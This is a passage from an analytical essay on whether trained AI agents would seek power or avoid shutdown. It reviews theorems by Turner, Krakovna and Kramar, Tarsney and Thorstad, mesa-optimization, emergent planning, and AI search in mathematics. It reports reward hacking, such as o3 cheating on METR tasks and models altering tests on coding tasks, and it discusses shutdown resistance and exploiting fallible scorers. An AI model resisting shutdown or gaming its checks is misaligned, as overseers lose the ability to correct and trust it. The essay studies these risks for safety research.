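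Now suppose a better method can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room with a key, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the agent would have gone for the sword. Swapping the two rewards would then make the method train an agent that leaves the room. The agent that stays isn't optimal, since it could have earned more by collecting both items, but the training is still retargetable. Go-Explore, which solved the game in 2021, is probably even more retargetable, because it can find most of the items and remember how to get back to them.

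Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can teach many tasks. In their view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 failed to resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complicated behavior, rather than because their rewards didn't favor it.

The critics' point about local search helps them most here. If training never finds a way for the agent to stay switched on, swapping rewards can't reinforce that behavior. But the point no longer applies once training can reach outcomes where the agent stays on, which may happen long before it reaches the best of them.

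### Goals that fit the training data

An agent might also learn a goal that differs from its reward, and developers shape that goal through training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for both. They consider all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal, and assume that the agent's goal is one of these. In CoinRun, for example, an agent learns to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level, so its behavior fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level.

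The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Suppose its goal gives a one-time reward of 5 for shutting down and a reward of 0.3 for every step at a nearby charging dock. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the dock forever is worth 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying at the dock is worth 50 and shutting down is worth 0.3, so the agent carries on. The agent encountered neither shutdown nor the dock in training, so both goals fit its training equally well.

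If there are n places like the dock, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor carrying on. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine. A place where the agent can stay counts if it is at most 22 steps away when γ is 0.9, or at most 459 steps away when γ is 0.99, so more places count for agents that care more about the future.

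The proof needs all of these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal that works like a reward function over states.
- Its goal is a random draw from all the reward functions that fit its behavior in training.
- It acts optimally for that goal, both in the situations it visited during training and in the new one.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
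- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high enough that at least one place counts as more than one visit.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.
- The shutdown action always works, and it leads to a state that the agent never saw in training and that gives its reward only once.

Krakovna and Kramar would like future work to relax their simplifying assumptions. Their list of those assumptions doesn't include optimality, which is part of their definitions.

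Optimality during training matters less here than it seems to. If the agent had played some training levels badly, a different set of goals would fit its behavior. But swapping a goal's rewards for two places the agent has never seen and can't reach from the training levels still wouldn't change how well that goal fits.

Some of the other assumptions matter a lot. For example, if every state had a reward of −1, the agent would get a total reward of −1 by shutting down and −10 by staying at the dock, so it would shut itself off.

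The random draw is the most doubtful assumption. In CoinRun, both goals that Krakovna and Kramar describe extend a feature of the training levels to new ones. An agent that learns either goal will value new states according to where the coin or the end of the level is. A goal that gave every unseen state an arbitrary reward would fit the training just as well, but we have little reason to think a network would learn it. Training can strongly favor some solutions that fit the data over others, as in the example with two weights.

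### What can a permutation tell us about one agent?

Turner no longer thinks these counts are much evidence about trained networks. Turner (2022), *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a PhD thesis that includes both sets of theorems, predicted that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. It also estimated a chance of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, but didn't lay out the full case for that number. Two years later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner joked about being an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" after writing two papers on them, and regretted spending thousands of hours on the theorems because of the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. He makes the same objection to the counting argument for schemers.

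In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the 2021 version of the first theorem in more detail. He argues that a case for catastrophe must show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The theorem is instead about avoiding shutdown, which mainly explains why people might fail to stop a system that already wanted to disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this substitution "premise shifting". "Power" in the theorem also just means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which would be useful even to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

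He is right about this gap, but an AI system that resists shutdown would be a serious problem even if it had no plans to take over.

In Thorstad's next example, developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave. If there are 99,000 places to settle in Dreamland and 1,000 outside it, then 99% of permutations favor going in. Someone who trusts the theorem should conclude that the danger is easy to fix. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same and value them about equally. But then we can no longer predict what an agent will do by counting states, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown also depends on counting them.

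This is a strong objection, because the count depends on how finely we divide up the world. We could describe shutdown as one state or as 99,000 without changing anything about the agent.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent from permutations. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four actions, the best action is a crime. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, or that adding more possible crimes to the list would make him more likely to commit one. His values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, neither of which works by shuffling values among actions. Similarly, he argues, a superintelligent system with imperfect training could still reliably learn that shutting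 down is better than disempowering humanity.

The comparison is a good objection to the theorem but a weaker reason for confidence. As evidence that AI systems understand such things, Thorstad reports that the language model GPT-4o cited good moral reasons for refusing to give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. But a system can know what people want and still do something else, as o3 did when it cheated on METR's tasks. If the theorem's random draw is a bad model of how training produces goals, we need a better model before we can say how likely a dangerous goal is.

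### How much survives if goals are random?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals. He keeps the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility, but doesn't choose a particular distribution over goals. He assumes only that all permutations of the agent's scores for outcomes are equally likely, that no set of scores is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

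If one choice gives such an agent every option that another does and more, the agent is more likely to take the first. This supports the claim that survival is useful for most goals, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, as it would if it were shut down. But most real choices open up some options and close off others, so it may be impossible to say which gives more power.

For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, leaving each of the rest at about 8%. An agent that would be happy with anything except one terrible outcome prefers to rule that outcome out, because this gives it a 100% chance of an outcome it is happy with, instead of about 92%. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to make that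 outcome more likely, because this gives it a 25% chance of getting it, instead of about 11%. To predict which choice an agent will make when we don't know its goals, we need to know how many outcomes it is likely to be happy with. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem.

Tarsney concludes that there is "an element of truth" in the idea that agents seek power by default, but that it may not help much with prediction. The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Such an agent has reason to seek that power under nearly any goal, unless getting it requires large sacrifices or the agent already expects to do very well without it. The idea is much less useful for prediction when many agents compete and none can hope to dominate. Tarsney also does not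 claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

The distribution over goals is therefore a much weaker point in these theorems than optimality. Replacing the maximizer with a satisficer, or even with a die, didn't change the two-thirds result, but changing the probability of each order of scores can change it completely. If designers get the robot to prefer cherries 95% of the time, a maximizer will go left 95% of the time, however many fruits there are on the right. If training is biased toward goals that require staying switched on, counting permutations could just as easily underestimate the danger.

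Even if SGD falls short of the optimum, it could be biased toward avoiding shutdown or away from it. Researchers could help show which by training agents on many rewards that developers might realistically use and counting how many avoid shutdown in new situations. That count would reflect the biases of training, which the permutations leave out.

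## Can a system trained by local search still search widely when it runs?

An agent that never found a way to avoid shutdown during training might still work one out later. This possibility is the best defense of the older arguments. Omohundro's chess robot and Yudkowsky's cauldron-filler compare plans and choose the one that scores highest, and the arguments don't depend on how they got the ability to plan. If SGD can produce a network that plans, or that works as part of a planner, the system may consider plans that SGD would never have found.

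### Direct and amortized optimization

The AI researcher Beren Millidge separates two kinds of optimization in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer to the problem in front of it:

answer = the option with the highest score on this problem

An amortized optimizer does most of the work in advance. Training adjusts a network until it maps many example problems to good answers, and a new problem then needs only a quick calculation:

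answer = network(this problem)

Suppose a courier has to visit ten addresses, which allows 3,628,800 possible orders. A direct optimizer could measure every route and choose the shortest. An amortized optimizer, trained on thousands of past days, would output an order similar to those that worked before. It is called "amortized" because the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses. If training takes as much computation as planning 1,000 routes directly, and running the trained network takes almost none, the network saves computation overall after about 1,000 routes.

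Millidge argues that almost all current machine learning is amortized. An image classifier maps pixels to labels. Turner's trash robot repeats and extends behavior that earned reward, without working out which action would earn the most reward.

Given more computing time, a direct optimizer can find an answer unlike any it has given before, while an amortized optimizer stays close to its training data. Millidge imagines asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. Better training would only make the model better at predicting what people today would write under that title. Millidge therefore expects amortized systems to be much safer, and thinks Yudkowsky's arguments are about a direct optimizer of unlimited power.

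One objection is that a network produced by amortized optimization can still do direct optimization itself, like the mesa-optimizers Hubinger and colleagues describe. If the courier's records always contain the shortest route, a network that searches for the shortest route will match them very well. So knowing how developers trained a system doesn't tell us whether it searches. Millidge accepts this possibility in a postscript but is unsure how likely it is.

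Direct optimizers and mesa-optimizers both do runtime search, which means searching over actions, plans or answers while the system is in use. The terms differ slightly because programmers can write a direct optimizer by hand, while a mesa-optimizer has to come out of training.

### Search that programmers add

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero combines a trained network with a hand-written search. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores sequences of moves, concentrating on those to which the network assigns a high probability or that have turned out well so far.

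Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of only 2%. If the search tries the move and finds that it forces checkmate, the search will explore that move more and more, and the program will play it. Gradient descent then trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. In the earlier program AlphaGo Zero, the updated network goes back into the search and the cycle repeats (DeepMind, 2017).

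AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead. When the program used search to look ahead, its rating was 5,185. At those ratings, the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

A trained system can search widely when it runs, though far from exhaustively. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest, because its network directed the search to better moves.

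Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to add search to a language model, but choosing among n samples can't make any kind of answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. If a model proposes a particular harmful plan once in a trillion attempts, the best of 10,000 answers has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of containing that plan.

This limit doesn't apply to a search that builds on partial results. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the model suggests each correct step 10% of the time. Its chance of producing the whole plan in one attempt is 10^-20. But if a scorer can recognize each correct step, the search needs only about 200 suggestions on average. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system by George Tsoukalas and colleagues that works roughly like this. Language models propose proof strategies, and the programming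 language Lean checks that each step is valid. The system solved nine previously unsolved Erdős problems.

### Search that training produces

Hubinger's group also asked when training would produce a network that searches without anyone building the search in. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. In their toy model, training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

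(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. The x isn't divided by N because the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best choices are:

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search (bits) | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

Search hardly helps when there are two kinds of situation, but it more than triples the total when there are a hundred. A short search procedure can also replace a long list of memorized responses, which matters if training favors simple solutions. *Institutional AI* (2026) concludes from arguments like these that mesa-optimization is likely in capable systems. Hubinger's group are more cautious, saying that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

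The toy model also assumes that training picks the best value of x, the kind of assumption critics object to. Hubinger's group discuss this separately as "reachability". A partly built planner may perform no better than no planner, so SGD might never produce a complete one, even if it would score very well. For SGD to reach a planner, there has to be a path to it along which performance improves at nearly every step.

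In at least one case, training by local search has produced a network that plans when it runs. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or model of the game.

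Bush's group trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal values and predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions traced paths from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and to drop routes that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait five moves before acting, the plans they read from the network became more accurate.

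They then changed the internal values to see whether the plans affected behavior. In levels where the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, changes to the last layer made it take the long route 98.8% of the time. Random changes of similar size did so 27.8% of the time.

This is good evidence that local search over weights can produce a search over plans. But the network suits the task unusually well, because its internal layout matches the grid and it repeats its calculations several times before each move. Bush's group leaves open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

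### Language models and the mathematics of 2026

Millidge thought the design of current networks made powerful mesa-optimizers unlikely, because search needs repetition and branching, while a single pass through a network has a fixed length. A language model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Millidge described this step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization.

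The search that trained systems do when they run is no longer very basic. In 2026, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After some encouragement, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks, reviewed one another's proofs and looked for counterexamples. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

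OpenAI used a much larger search on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents exchanged almost 5 million messages and found a proof that the flow can break down, with part of the fluid becoming infinitely fast. The search took 88 hours and cost an estimated several million dollars. A year earlier, such systems had made much smaller advances. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the AI system AlphaEvolve, tested on 67 problems, improved slightly on the best known results for 23, matched them on 36 and fell short on eight.

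The clearest example of reach is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable in July 2026. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, such as one that turns three numbers into three others. Near each point, such a map stretches volumes by some factor. According to the conjecture, if that factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place. The map found with Fable has a factor of −2 everywhere (the minus sign means it also flips shapes over), yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0).

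The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), says the check is extremely quick but thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find the map. The map's coefficients have to satisfy 1,329 equations for the factor to be constant, and a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients. Even if each coefficient in the map's three polynomials could take only three values, there would be about 10^172 maps to try.

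A search that exploits structure has far fewer options to check. Tao rebuilds the map from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three pairs give the same cubic. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. We can't tell from the map how much of that work was search and how much was learned intuition.

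People also narrowed the search in some of these cases. The Navier-Stokes proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. But the results leave little doubt that networks trained by local search can, as part of larger systems, find answers that their training never had to find.

### From proofs to plans

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Williams (2026) recalls this scenario in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* because Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Their proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and producing it did not lead to the outcome Bostrom imagined.

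This shows that a system can search extremely hard for a proof without searching for ways to seize more computers, though it doesn't refute Bostrom, whose AI's only goal was the proof and who assumed it was able to take over the solar system. AlphaZero is an even simpler case, because its only options are the legal moves. However long it searches, it will never consider an action outside the game, such as bribing the referee.

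Mathematics also has an unusually good scorer in Lean. It accepts a bizarre proof as readily as an elegant one and rejects either if a step is wrong, so a wide search can't easily exploit it. The weak point is the statement being proved, because humans still have to make sure it means what they intended, as Quanta Magazine notes. Suppose someone stated the Jacobian conjecture but forgot to require a constant stretching factor. The map that squares every number would then be a counterexample, since it sends 1 and −1 to the same place. A search would find this disproof almost immediately, and Lean would accept it.

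Most scorers are much easier to fool. Suppose one attempted proof in 100,000 is correct, and one in 1,000 is wrong but an AI judge accepts it. Among 10,000 attempts, we should expect about ten wrong proofs that the judge accepts, while the chance of even one correct proof is about 10%. As the search widens, it becomes nearly certain to find a wrong proof that the judge accepts long before it is likely to find a correct one. This is how the falling scores in best-of-n experiments and Yudkowsky's edge instantiation can arise even when the search doesn't find the global optimum.

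Yudkowsky takes the Riemann proof as a serious warning. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the methods should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Williams also gives the skeptical alternative, that the abilities behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

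A wedding plan is hard to test because no program can quickly tell whether the guests will enjoy themselves. If search stays weak wherever the scorer is unreliable, the danger is smaller than the mathematical results suggest. But some flawed objectives are easy to test. A program can check a bank balance even faster than a proof, but a high balance doesn't mean anyone earned the money honestly. An agent that can send messages, run programs and make payments has many more ways to raise that balance than AlphaZero has to win a game. It may also find ways to alter the test, as language models have already done on coding tasks.

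The agent would still need a reason to use those options. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the danger they describe. The Sokoban network searches for routes and, as far as anyone knows, has no goal beyond solving the puzzle. A language model can search for a proof and then for a cheap flight, with no reason to resist being moved from the first task to the second. To resist being switched off for the reasons Omohundro gave, it would need a goal that lasts as long as the plan does, though a single task that runs for several weeks might be enough.
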